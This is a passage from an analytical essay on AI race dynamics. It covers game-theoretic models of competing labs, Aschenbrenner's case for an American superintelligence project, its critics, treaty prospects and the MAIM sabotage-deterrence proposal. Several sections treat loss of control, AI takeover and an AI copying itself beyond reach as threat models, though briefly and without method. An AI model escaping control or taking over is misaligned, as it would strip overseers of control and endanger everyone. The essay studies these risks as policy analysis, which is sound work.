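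One result is that when more firms share a fixed pool of resources, each puts a larger fraction of its share into speed. This raises both total speed and the conditional risk, meaning the chance of doom if AGI arrives. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two firms each have 60 chips and each use 30 for speed. If three firms split the same 120 chips, each might use 24 of its 40 for speed. The total used for speed would then rise from 60 chips to 72, leaving 12 fewer for safety.

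The model also has a critical market size, the number of firms above which a firm's expected payoff from reaching AGI turns from positive to negative. Firms race even above it. Suppose AGI is worth 100 to the firm that wins, and doom is worth −100 to every firm, whether or not it took part. If the chance of doom is 60%, winning has an expected value of 0.4 × 100 − 0.6 × 100 = −20, but losing to a rival has an expected value of −60. A firm that can't stop its rivals is therefore better off winning than losing, even though it expects a loss either way. In UChicago Harris (2026), an article about the research published by the authors' own university, Dziuda gives this as the reason firms might keep racing. The article suggests it could explain why some AI executives warn about the technology while spending billions on it.

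If doom were worth −1,000 instead of −100, the two expected values would be −560 and −600, and winning would still be better by 40. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the same conclusion in a model of when to deploy AGI. The catastrophe appears in every player's payoff, so it cancels out, and making it worse does not deter anyone. Fudenberg and Koh instead find that a high enough risk rules out perpetual racing. In their model, the danger grows as the fastest firm's capability pulls ahead of what safety research can handle, so a firm that slows down can make itself safer too. The cancellation works only if a player believes the catastrophe is about as likely whatever that player does. A minor competitor might reasonably believe that, but it is much less plausible for the United States or China.

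Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI forward. If the number of firms is below the critical market size, the extra resources can also make AGI safer when it arrives, because developers can spend more on safety as well as speed. Above that size, they raise the conditional risk. Even if the conditional risk falls, the total risk over a given period could rise, because AGI becomes more likely to arrive in that period. For example, if AGI has a 50% chance of arriving within ten years and a 20% chance of causing doom if it does, the total risk is 10%. If more funding raises the chance of arrival to 80% and lowers the conditional risk to 15%, the total risk rises to 12%.

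### When the new project brings its own money

Most sovereign AI projects add both a competitor and new computing power, rather than splitting a fixed pool, because governments spend their own money on chips. The economist Gan (2026) models this situation more closely in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, where each added lab has its own computing power.

Each lab in the model chooses what share of its computing power to spend on capability research. Going slower allows more time for safety research but delays the payoff and may lose the lab a prize for commercial leadership. A lab accepts one more month of delay only if it would reduce the hazard, the accumulated danger of catastrophe, by at least a certain amount. For *N* racing labs this hurdle is

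*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*

where *r* is the monthly discount rate, *κ* is how strongly the prize depends on arriving early, and *π* is the prize's share of the industry's total value. The first term grows with *N* because each lab counts only its own share of the danger it creates for everyone. The second grows because there are more rivals from whom a lab can take the prize. With *r* at 0.25% a month and *κ* at 7.5%, three labs with a *π* of 0.5 have a hurdle of 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3%. For two labs *π* is 0.6, and the hurdle is 0.5% + 4.5%, or 5%.

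| Racing labs | Hurdle per month | Computing power for capability research | Months from AI that automates coding to AI that beats top experts | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 5.0% | 11% | 28 | 53% |
| Three | 8.3% | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Four | 10.6% | 95% | 15 | 81% |

These numbers describe a scenario. The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose *κ* so that three labs would use half their computing power for research. The table also assumes that the industry's total hazard at a given pace is the same however many labs there are. When Gan instead gives each lab a fixed hazard, labs may race less hard as their number grows, but the total risk still rises with each lab added, from one to five.

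A real national project resembles a new lab in this model only if it can compete for the lead. In Armstrong's version where everyone knows every capability, suppose enmity is 0.5, the leader's capability is 0.9 and the runner-up's is 0.6. The leader's safety is then the 0.3 lead divided by 0.5, or 0.6, and the chance of disaster is 40%. A newcomer at 0.3 doesn't change this, but one at 0.8 narrows the lead to 0.1 and doubles the chance of disaster to 80%. National models far behind the frontier, like Switzerland's Apertus, are therefore unlikely to speed up the race, while a $500 billion project among middle powers might. Even the new money may not add much computing power at first. If chip factories are already running at full capacity, a government that outbids the existing labs is partly dividing a fixed supply of chips.

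A newcomer's priorities also matter. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a cautious public project can sometimes improve outcomes. According to UChicago Harris, a government project that put safety before speed could offer a safer path to AGI and encourage private competitors to be more careful. But a project set up to beat a foreign rival would hardly put safety before speed, and one too slow to worry the leading labs would have little influence on them.

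### When existing projects merge

A merger that keeps all the chips and staff is the reverse of splitting a fixed pool of resources, so Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' result implies lower total speed and lower conditional risk. Dziuda suggests that policy could limit the number of competitors and support those that remain. Armstrong's and Gan's models fit a merger less well, because going from three teams or labs to two in them removes a competitor along with all its resources.

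Which projects merge also matters. In the last example, a merger between the leader and the runner-up would widen the lead and allow more caution. But if two followers at 0.6 and 0.5 pooled their work and reached 0.8, the chance of disaster would double, as it did with a strong newcomer.

National mergers may also raise enmity. Managers at one American lab probably don't see another American lab's success as a disaster, but a government might well see a rival state's success as one. Suppose three American labs and one Chinese lab are racing with an average enmity of 0.5, and the American labs merge into a state project, which doubles the enmity to 1. If nobody knows any capabilities, safety depends on *e* × *n*, which is 2 before and after the merger. With *μ* = 1, the chance of disaster stays at 50%. If all capabilities are public, it rises from 61% to 67%. A merger across the rival countries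 would reduce both the number of projects and the enmity, and Armstrong and colleagues list joint projects among the ways to reduce enmity.

### How the conclusions depend on the assumptions

In all three models, a single winner takes the prize. If the runners-up could also do well, developers would have less reason to hurry. When Gan halves *κ*, three labs put only 8% of their computing power into research, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 49%. If labs published every capability finding immediately, none could get ahead of the others, and they would slow to the pace they would choose together, though foreign rivals could read the findings too. But if several projects finish, each might cause a disaster. If each has an independent 10% chance of doing so, the chance of at least one disaster is 19% with two projects and 27% with three. A new project might therefore add danger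 even if it made nobody hurry.

The trade-off between speed and safety may be less strict than Armstrong's scores or the economists' fixed budgets imply. Companies also use computing power to serve customers. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan 2026) models a regulator that moves some of this power to safety research, which lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51% without delaying any advance in capability. Customers who prefer safer products could also make caution profitable. However, racing labs may offset part of the benefit. In Gan's racing model, when every lab must raise its safety share from 5% to 25%, the labs also raise their research share from 50% to 75%, and the risk falls only to 54%. A state laboratory with few customers has this computing power available from the start, and could put all of it into speed.

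Regulation makes the largest difference. If a common rule sets one research pace for all labs to maximise their joint payoff, Gan's hurdle falls from 8.3% to *r*, or 0.25%. The takeoff then lasts 69 months instead of 18, and the chance of catastrophe is 6%. The hurdle no longer depends on the number of labs, so with a good common rule it matters much less whether a country has one project or five. But the rule has to limit speed. On 29 September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which provides for safety controls and outside audits. Gan concludes that the accord would not slow the race, because each lab would still gain as much from going faster.

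One government cannot impose such a rule on another, so unilateral restraint may be the useful comparison for a national project. UChicago Harris reports that if a firm convincingly commits to caution, its competitors should slow down. Gan's results are less encouraging. If one of three labs slows to the pace of the common rule, the others cut their research share only from 50% to 35%, and the industry gets 27% of the safety benefit it would get if all three slowed. With *N* labs, a small slowdown by one makes the others slow down only if the prize is more than *N*(*N* − 2) times what each lab would keep without it. That threshold is zero for two labs but eight for four, so restraint looks more promising between two national projects than among many developers. Two governments could also agree to slow down together, if each trusted the other enough. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) finds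 that both would gain, but that computing power keeps growing during a pause, so each year a government that secretly broke the agreement could catch up with the paused frontier faster.

Finally, developers in these models learn nothing from their rivals' safety work. In reality, a new project might discover a dangerous flaw or a better safeguard and share it. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that firms may wait for rivals to run the first experiments, which can leave too few firms in the market. They also find a race to the bottom more likely when firms' technologies are similar, which suggests that a new project using different methods would be less harmful than a copy. Learning does not end the race, however. In Gan's model, if shared findings made safety research 25% more productive, the chance of catastrophe would fall to 63% at the old pace, but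 the labs would speed up and bring it back to 66%. A secret national project would also contribute little to this shared knowledge, though its staff could still read other developers' papers.

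## The proposal for an American project to reach superintelligence first

In the race models, developers hurry because they fear that someone else will finish first. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks the United States has good reason for that fear. In *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays published in June 2024, he argued that the country must reach superintelligence before China does, through a government project. That November the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended a programme to race to AGI. Aschenbrenner has founded an investment firm focused on AGI, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2024), so he has a financial interest in the subject.

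The argument has four premises:

1. Superintelligence is near.
2. It will give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, even over a nuclear power.
3. If the United States does not get it first, a rival will.
4. A state project is the safest way to get it first.

### The reasons for each premise

Aschenbrenner derives his dates by extending past growth in computing power, spending and algorithmic efficiency. *Summary of Situational Awareness* gives his forecast as AGI by about 2027 and superintelligence roughly a year later, because AGI would speed up AI research. In the chapter *The Project*, however, he expects superintelligence by 2030. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, objected that the forecast rested on assumptions that needed more scrutiny. The premise that AI would speed up AI research looks stronger now. In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues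 wrote that the first stages of an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly build better AI systems, are arguably visible in the work that coding agents do for AI developers.

Aschenbrenner supports the military premise with the 1991 Gulf War in another chapter, *The Free World Must Prevail*. He points out that Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but an American-led coalition with weapons 20 to 30 years more advanced won the ground war in 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people, and Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could matter as much, because billions of AI scientists could fit a century of military progress into less than a decade.

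Iraq had no nuclear weapons, so he argues separately that superintelligence would overcome a nuclear deterrent. Better sensors could find submarines and mobile missile launchers, tiny drones could sabotage the weapons, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for each missile. He adds that a lead of a few months might suffice if the intelligence explosion is fast enough.

Aschenbrenner granted in 2024 that the American labs were well ahead of China's. But he thought China could catch up if its leaders took AGI seriously, just as Google had mounted a serious challenge to OpenAI within 18 months of looking far behind. China could already make AI chips that cost only two to three times as much as NVIDIA's for the same performance. In a decade it had added about as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total, and he expected power to limit the largest data centres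 more than chips would. He also thought China could steal whatever it still lacked, since the most important algorithmic ideas could be explained in a one-hour call. The consultancy Gladstone AI concludes in *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every American frontier lab.

His greatest fear is that a Chinese victory could lead to a permanent dictatorship. Past dictators needed soldiers and police, who could refuse orders or rebel, but a leader with an army of obedient robots would not need them.

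Aschenbrenner favours a state project partly for security, because he doubts that any company could keep out Chinese intelligence without government help, including strict vetting, isolated workplaces and physical protection for data centres. He also objects to leaving superintelligence in the hands of company executives, who might use it to overthrow the government. American courts, elections and the duty of officers to refuse illegal orders have restrained the military for centuries, while the special governance structures of AI labs, he writes, collapsed the first time anyone tested them. Finally, he thinks ordinary regulation would be too slow for a year in which the situation changes every week. He is confident that a government would handle that year better than start-ups would, but not that it would handle it well.

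Aschenbrenner's project would not have to be fully nationalised. The labs, cloud companies and government might form a joint venture similar to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing, in which Congress would provide money and the Senate would confirm senior officials. He presents this mainly as a prediction that the government will step in by 2027 or 2028, whether or not people want it to. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* offers electricity, steel and computing as counterexamples, because armies depend on all three but the government mostly just buys them. Dubach's retrospective, *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, finds the forecasts about computing and energy more convincing than those about politics, and notes that Washington has loosened export controls although Aschenbrenner expected it to tighten security.

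The Commission's narrower proposal, in its *2024 Annual Report to Congress*, calls for a race to AGI, but the recommendation doesn't claim that the winner could disarm a nuclear power. According to the news site MeriTalk, this was the first of 32 recommendations. Congress would allow broad, multiyear contracts, and the Pentagon would give the work a "DX" rating, its highest priority for supplies. The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China* quotes the Commission's view that the two countries were "neck and neck" in critical technologies, with different leaders in different technologies. Jacob Helberg, a commissioner who also advised the head of the software company Palantir, said that the first countries to exploit rapid technological change can often shift the balance of power. That is a good reason to invest in AI, but a much weaker reason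 to accept a serious risk of catastrophe, since countries have survived many such shifts.

### Why the same premises count against a race

In their critique, Katzke and Futerman grant that superintelligence would bring a decisive advantage and that governments know it. They also assume that governments care above all about their own survival, which advocates of the race usually cite to explain why America must run it. From these assumptions they derive three dangers, each of which the United States would have to overcome to benefit from winning.

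They begin with war. If an American project is about to make China's nuclear deterrent useless, China has a strong reason to attack the project first. They see only three ways for the United States to avoid this:

- China does not understand what superintelligence could do. But then it would not be racing, and the United States would have no need to race either.
- China does not know how close the project is. This is unlikely, because a project on that scale would need enormous data centres, a great deal of power and many researchers.
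- China thinks it has a good chance of winning. But then the race is close, and neither side has time to spare for safety.

Chinese spies make the problem worse for the United States. If they succeed, China keeps up and the project gains little. If they fail, China falls behind and has more reason to attack.

Katzke and Futerman also cite a war game about such a race, in which the players who fell behind regularly turned to military conflict, though players in a game don't face the real losses of war. Rendall and colleagues doubt that many governments would risk nuclear war over a rival's apparently harmless computing, especially while their leaders regard superintelligence as science fiction. They think an attack becomes much more likely if a rival can see that an intelligence explosion has begun. The danger of war may therefore stay low until shortly before the end of the race.

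The next danger is loss of control. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely it is in general, but they argue that the military premise raises both its severity and its probability. An AI that could defeat every army could also defeat its makers' army. It would also probably have to improve very quickly, because slow improvement would give rivals time to catch up, steal it or stop it. Quick improvement leaves researchers little time to test whether their control methods still work on a much more capable system. A race adds to the risk by drawing people and computing power away from safety research.

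Even if the United States avoids war and keeps control of its AI, a few people would command a technology that nobody at home could resist. Katzke and Futerman think this defeats the main purpose of the race, which is to protect democracy. Aschenbrenner replies that the American military could already seize power, and that existing institutions have prevented it. But those institutions rely on people who can refuse orders, and he expects robots to remove that obstacle for a Chinese dictator. Robots would remove it for an American president too, unless their designers made them refuse illegal orders. Katzke and Futerman say that an AI would need principles of this kind, but doubt that anyone could work them out with public input during a secret race.

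### From a prisoner's dilemma to a trust dilemma

Someone could accept all these dangers and still think a race unavoidable. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other side does, even though both would be better off if neither raced. Katzke and Futerman think the United States and China are instead in a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does. They illustrate it with payoffs like these, where a higher number is better for that country:

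| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US holds back | US 10, China 10 | US 0, China 2 |
| US races | US 2, China 0 | US 1, China 1 |

The two situations differ in how each government ranks the outcomes:

- Trust dilemma: both hold back > racing alone > both race > holding back alone.
- Prisoner's dilemma: racing alone > both hold back > both race > holding back alone.

In the trust dilemma, each government will make the choice it expects the other to make, whether that is to hold back or to race. Mutual restraint and a mutual race are therefore both stable, because neither government gains by changing course alone.

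Holding back is the better choice for the United States if it thinks the probability that China will also hold back is above 1/9, or about 11%. If that probability is *p*, holding back is worth 10*p* to the United States, and racing is worth 2*p* + 1 × (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Katzke and Futerman infer from this kind of reasoning that inspections could be far from perfect and still prevent a race.

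This inference depends on the size of the payoffs as well as their order. In the table, holding back alone is only one point worse than a mutual race. Someone who accepts the military premise may well regard Chinese domination as a disaster worth −50 instead of 0. With that payoff, the United States should hold back only if it is more than 86% sure that China will too. But a mutual race is also close to a disaster if it is likely to end in nuclear war or loss of control. If a mutual race is worth −40 instead of 1, and racing alone is still worth 2, the threshold falls to about 56%.

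Katzke and Futerman give an example in which a government that cares only about national survival would build superintelligence despite knowing the danger. Suppose American leaders believe they have a 10% chance of losing control if they build it, and that China has a 20% chance of building it if they don't. They think a Chinese superintelligence would be as bad as losing control of their own, whether China dominates them or loses control itself. They would then build it. But if inspections reduced the chance of a secret Chinese project to 5%, the same leaders would hold back.

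In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) arrive at a trust dilemma through a different argument. They begin with the prisoner's dilemma they think advocates of racing have in mind, and change one payoff after each part of their argument. The payoff numbers are meant only to rank the outcomes.

| Payoff to one country | Both hold back | It races alone | Both race | It holds back alone |
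|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advocates' view | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| After counting the risks of a race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| After doubting the decisive advantage | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| After counting the gains from cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

In Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's argument, the risks alone do not end the prisoner's dilemma, because they lower a country's payoff only when both countries race. Racing alone would still be a country's best outcome if it brought a decisive advantage, which they question. Katzke and Futerman accept that it would bring one but still conclude that the countries face a trust dilemma, because they think a country that races alone is also in great danger.

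Their argument is strong on war and power concentration. A rival can bomb a project without having one of its own, and a monopoly on superintelligence is dangerous at home even if no other country was competing. The argument is weaker on loss of control, because a country with no competitor could go slowly, although it might still be unprepared if its AI suddenly improved.

### Whether a treaty could work

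Aschenbrenner expects any agreement not to build superintelligence to collapse, because he thinks a lead of a few months could be decisive. He compares such an agreement to complete nuclear disarmament. The superpowers could safely reduce their arsenals in the 1980s, he argues, because each kept thousands of weapons, so neither could win by secretly building more. If both had gone down to zero, either could have dominated the other with a secret crash programme.

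Katzke and Futerman reply that cheating would be hard to hide and unattractive to a government that understood the dangers. They draw on the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because inspections thorough enough to catch cheating tend to reveal military secrets. Inspections work best when a weapon is easy to tell apart from civilian technology and not spread throughout the economy and the armed forces. Katzke and Futerman concede that AI in general meets neither condition. But they think a superintelligence project would stand out, because it would need the largest data centres, which satellites can see. Governments could keep their military AI elsewhere, so that inspectors would learn little about it. Whistleblowers, outside auditors and controls built into chips could provide further checks.

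This may be too optimistic. A satellite can show that a data centre exists but not whether its chips are serving customers or training a forbidden model. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that their plan would be harder to carry out if developers could spread training across many sites or train with far fewer chips. Rendall and colleagues expect better algorithms to make superintelligence possible on widely available hardware in the long run. A treaty might therefore only delay superintelligence by some years, though those years would be valuable if researchers used them to learn how to control it.

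Enforcement is another weak point. Katzke and Futerman hope that fear of war would be enough to keep governments from cheating. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think the penalties would have to be very strong, perhaps severe economic sanctions, and admit that few people have made concrete proposals. Besides agreed limits on development, they recommend other cooperation, such as joint research on safety techniques and on preventing misuse. Rendall and colleagues add that a country can publish safety methods on its own initiative, because it does not want its rivals to lose control either. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

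Holding back could also let a less careful country take the lead. None of these critics recommends that the United States simply stop while China races. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what it should do if China were certain to race regardless, because they think no country is certain to do so. An American race would itself make China more likely to race, by frightening its leaders and persuading them that an agreement is hopeless. Rendall and colleagues, who doubt that China is racing yet, point out that the United States has allowed NVIDIA to sell China its H200 chips under certain conditions, which is odd behaviour for a country in a race. But even if China is holding back now, that is only modest evidence of what its leaders would do once they believed superintelligence was close.

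### Using a lead to buy time

Aschenbrenner accepts that superintelligence could escape human control, and sees this as a further reason to race. If the United States had to stop for six months in the middle of the intelligence explosion to make its systems safe, he argues, a two-year lead would leave it still 18 months ahead, while a two-month lead would leave it four months behind. Under his proposal, once the United States had clearly won, it would offer China a share of the peaceful benefits and promise not to interfere in its affairs if China gave up its own project and followed safety rules.

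The race model of Armstrong and colleagues gives this some support. When every team's capability is public, the leader can take more safety precautions the further ahead it is. But the model leaves out theft and war. A two-year lead could disappear in a day if China stole the model weights and had enough chips to run them. If China could not steal them, the lead itself might provoke it to attack. The project would need a lead wide enough to allow a pause, and would also have to keep China from acting on its fear of that lead.

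Aschenbrenner says that one purpose of the deal is to prevent a last-ditch attack. But China would have to trust the promise of a government that could soon disarm it and could later break the promise with little risk. China also wouldn't see the terms until it had lost. An earlier offer, with some way for China to check that the United States was keeping to it, would be more credible, but it would also be much closer to the kind of agreement that Aschenbrenner dismisses.

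Rendall and colleagues object that the American government might not want to use its lead for safety. They note that the Trump administration has declared "global AI dominance" its goal but has shown little concern about whether a superintelligence would have the right aims. A later administration might be more careful, and a project could have rules that make a pause easier, such as the stopping board proposed in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*. Without such rules, the leaders of a project set up to win would be tempted to use their lead to get further ahead.

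Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum explain why the ability to stop matters to safety research. Much of this research tests models for dangerous abilities or hidden aims, and a test result is of little use to a developer who cannot risk delaying the next model. Racing also leaves less time for research at each level of capability. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of AI, or to use it as an assistant, before the next replaces it. Advocates of racing reply that safety researchers need advanced systems to study, but that is a stronger reason to build such systems than to replace them quickly.

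Controlling the AI would not remove every danger either. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list five: an AI with the wrong goals takes over, people misuse an AI that obeys them, a rival starts a preventive war, many smaller disruptions add up to a collapse, or people gradually hand power to AI systems because their competitors do. If each had an independent 5% chance of causing a catastrophe (an invented figure), the total risk would be about 23%, and perfect technical control of the AI would lower it only to about 19%. The other four dangers depend largely on laws, treaties and institutions, which take time to change however capable the AI is. If an AI takeover were much more likely than the other four, solving the technical problem would help far more.

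### The national project compared with other futures

The discussion of baselines compared three of the four futures that the MIRI team rates in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*. In the fourth, countries slow one another down by threatening to sabotage any project that gets too far ahead.

| Future | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
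| American national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Lightly regulated companies | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threats of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

The national project has the worst rating, or ties for it, on everything except misuse, where it benefits from keeping its models away from terrorists and from having one authority that can impose safeguards.

The MIRI team says the project would have to do seven things: stay ahead of other countries, keep advanced AI from terrorists, avoid war, overcome any technical limits, build AI that stays under control, turn its lead into a decisive advantage, and prevent a power grab at home. Even if each had an independent 90% chance of success, the project would have only a 48% chance of achieving all seven. Not every failure would be a catastrophe, though. A project that hit a technical limit, for instance, might waste a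 great deal of money but harm nobody.

An advocate of the project can fairly object that the ratings compare futures that are not equally achievable. The MIRI team calls a halt difficult to implement and admits that it is not a complete strategy. The "low" ratings describe a halt that works, but an attempt at one might fail. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a successful halt carried a 5% risk of catastrophe, a national project 30%, and a failed attempt at a halt 40%, because the attempt wasted time that the United States could have used to build its lead. Trying for a halt would then be the better choice only if it had more than about a 29% chance of success. Someone who thought the chance was lower could agree with the MIRI team about the danger of each future and still support the project.

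The team's own research agenda includes ways to reduce the harm from a failed attempt. The team suggests building the means to monitor and stop AI development before anyone decides to use them, and asks how a national project could recognise that its strategy had become too dangerous and switch to a safer one. A government could do much of this while still unsure whether to race.

### If the military advantage is only partial

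Aschenbrenner's argument depends most on the premise that China will race whatever the United States does. If China could be relied on to hold back, the United States could develop AI slowly and get most of the benefits with much less danger. Katzke and Futerman's argument depends most on the claim that a country is worse off racing alone than if both countries hold back. If a single country could win safely, the situation would instead be a prisoner's dilemma, and an agreement would need strong penalties as well as inspections.

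Both arguments also assume that reaching superintelligence first would bring a decisive military advantage, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give several reasons to doubt this. One generation of AI may be only slightly better than the last, so a country might have to be many generations ahead to dominate a rival, while the rival keeps catching up by copying or stealing models. They cite the political scientists Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who looked at earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity and concluded that a lead in AI was unlikely to turn quickly into military dominance. Even a brilliant weapon design is of limited use until factories can mass-produce it. An intelligence explosion could still create a wide gap, but it would also raise the chance that no government stayed in control of the winning AI.

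Suppose that superintelligence makes a country richer and its army stronger, but its rivals keep a working nuclear deterrent. The country that came second would be worse off, but it would survive and could continue to catch up. The United States would have much less reason to sacrifice safety for speed, and China would have much less reason to attack. An American project could still make sense as a way to protect model weights or adopt AI in the armed forces, purposes closer to what the Commission's evidence supports. But a secret laboratory would be a poor way to spread AI through the economy, and spreading it might matter more than reaching superintelligence first.

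A partial advantage might also make an agreement harder to reach. Because racing alone would be less dangerous, each government could be tempted to gain an edge while the other held back, as in ordinary arms races. The agreement would have to cover many more kinds of AI, which Katzke and Futerman consider infeasible. But the agreement's failure would be less dangerous, at least with regard to war.

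If superintelligence gave the United States only a partial advantage over China, the risks of losing control of the AI and of concentrating power would not shrink in proportion. An AI that could not disarm China might still help to create a pandemic or copy itself beyond anyone's reach, and a president might be able to crush opposition at home without being able to defeat a nuclear power. A partial advantage would leave these dangers in place while removing the strongest reason for accepting them, so it weakens the case for racing more than the case against it.

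That assumes governments know the advantage is partial. If they wrongly believe it is decisive, they may race and even attack each other for more power than either could obtain. Rendall and colleagues worry that American talk of a race could help create that belief in Beijing, and they say much of the lobbying behind that talk comes from the technology industry.

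## The proposal to deter national projects by threatening sabotage

Katzke and Futerman treat the chance of a rival's attack as a reason not to race. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang (2025) argue that fear of an attack could stop states from racing. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which neither side attacks because the other could still destroy it in return. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, Schmidt is a former chief of Google, and Wang is an AI executive.

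*Superintelligence Strategy* predicts that powerful states will sabotage any rival AI project that comes close to dominance, and it recommends that governments organise this threat so that it discourages such projects without starting a war.

### Why a state would act before the project is finished

Like Aschenbrenner, the three think that a country with the only superintelligence might overcome its rivals' nuclear deterrents, and a promise not to use that power would hardly reassure anyone. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) doubt that Russia would take any comfort from American assurances.

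The main concern in "Superintelligence Strategy" is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the work of designing their successors. This could set off an intelligence explosion that leaves rivals unable to catch up with the leading country, or that escapes that country's control. Rivals therefore have reason to fear the project whether it succeeds or fails.

The rival also has reason to act early, since it could hardly stop a country that already had superintelligence. An unfinished project is more vulnerable because frontier AI needs data centres too big and hot to put underground easily, most labs have weak security, and powerful states could block the supply of advanced hardware for months or years. A rival could begin with covert interference, move on to open cyberattacks, and attack the data centres physically as a last resort. A government that expects this may decide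 that a bid for dominance isn't worth making.

To keep the threat stable, Hendrycks and colleagues ask states to make clear which projects would provoke sabotage and how the response would escalate, so that a rival has time to back down. They also ask states to avoid protecting their projects so heavily that others become alarmed, and to let inspectors check what their data centres are doing. Hendrycks and Khoja hope inspections could eventually supplement spying and lead to an agreement that states can enforce.

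### Compared with nuclear deterrence

Under MAIM, states threaten to sabotage a rival's AI project before it is complete, rather than to retaliate after an attack as in nuclear deterrence. Hendrycks and Khoja compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, and object when critics judge it by the standards of nuclear retaliation. For instance, fear of sabotage can deter a government even if it would never find out who was responsible. But either kind of threat works better if the forbidden step is visible, both sides know what it is, the response is effective and the damage stays limited.

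Progress towards superintelligence is much harder to observe than a missile launch, which satellites can spot within minutes. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (Arnold, 2025) argues that Hendrycks and colleagues underestimate this difficulty. Even developers can't reliably predict what their next model will be able to do, as MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) points out, and they often find ways to make a finished model more capable. A foreign government has to judge all this from outside. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that the threat of sabotage will persuade rivals to admit inspectors. MIRI calls this circular, because a state would need inspectors in order to know when to carry out the threat. It is probably not entirely circular, since ordinary spying could give a rough picture that inspections later improve, but that takes time. Hendrycks and Khoja expect a recursion,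 in which AI systems develop better AI systems, to need months or years to produce superintelligence. If it took only weeks, a rival might find out too late to stop it.

Sabotage is also less reliable than a nuclear strike. Developers can return to a saved version of a model and replace damaged hardware. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. The MIRI analysis mentions war games in which the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects covertly. The sabotage slowed both countries down, but the analysis's author had not yet seen it stop AI development in any game.

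A delay may not be enough to deter anyone. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, argue that a government that halts its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so it might as well try. Suppose a project costs 1 and success is worth 20. If sabotage stops 90% of attempts, trying is still worth 0.1 × 20 − 1 = 1, which is better than giving up. To deter the government, the rival would have to stop more than 95% of attempts or punish every attempt with a further loss of more than 1. If success were worth 200 and sabotage still stopped 90% of attempts, that further loss would have to be more than 19. As the prize grows, the threat depends more on harm outside the project and becomes more like a threat of ordinary war.

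*The jackpot jinx or why superintelligence strategy is wrong* goes further and claims that MAIM cannot settle into a Nash equilibrium. That is too strong, since restraint is the better choice in this example once sabotage is reliable enough or the punishment heavy enough. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat is useful even against a government that continues its project, because that government would have to spend money on protection and might choose slower, less alarming methods. This would slow the race, but a better-protected project would also leave the rival with fewer mild ways to respond.

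Sabotage has a clear advantage over nuclear weapons in limiting the damage, because interfering with a training run might kill nobody. According to Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, Henry Kissinger saw in the 1950s that American threats of all-out nuclear war were too dangerous to be credible, and the United States later gave itself smaller options. MAIM has smaller options from the start. But the victim of sabotage decides how to respond. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, note that American nuclear policy in 2018 left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. They think Chinese leaders might rather risk American domination than nuclear war, so the United States might treat a Chinese threat to sabotage its projects as a bluff.

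Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if better defences made covert sabotage and cyberattacks ineffective, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, which they consider dangerously unstable. A national project could hasten this, since tighter security is one of the main arguments for having one. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, suggests that supporters of MAIM should build data centres in remote places and not aim for the highest level of cybersecurity. The project would then have to keep out terrorists and criminals while remaining vulnerable to attack by a rival superpower.

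Finally, a nuclear attack crosses an obvious line, while AI improves gradually. Hendrycks and Khoja would draw the line at a huge fleet of AI systems designing the next generation without people, but no sharp boundary separates a lab where AI does 90% of the research from one where it does all of it. They answer that a vague line can still deter. The United States has never said exactly which cyberattack would bring a nuclear response, and no rival has taken down its power grid. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because a country can easily stay far away from attacking a power grid, while AI companies move towards that line through ordinary work and can make money at every step.

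MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Other governments could monitor this more easily, but the world would wait longer for some of AI's benefits. Both sides would also have to believe that the line matters. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI (2025)* warns that disagreement about the stakes could undermine deterrence. Delaney observes that influential people in China seem more sceptical than their American counterparts that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. They might therefore not react until it was too late.

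### Three outcomes of an uncoordinated race

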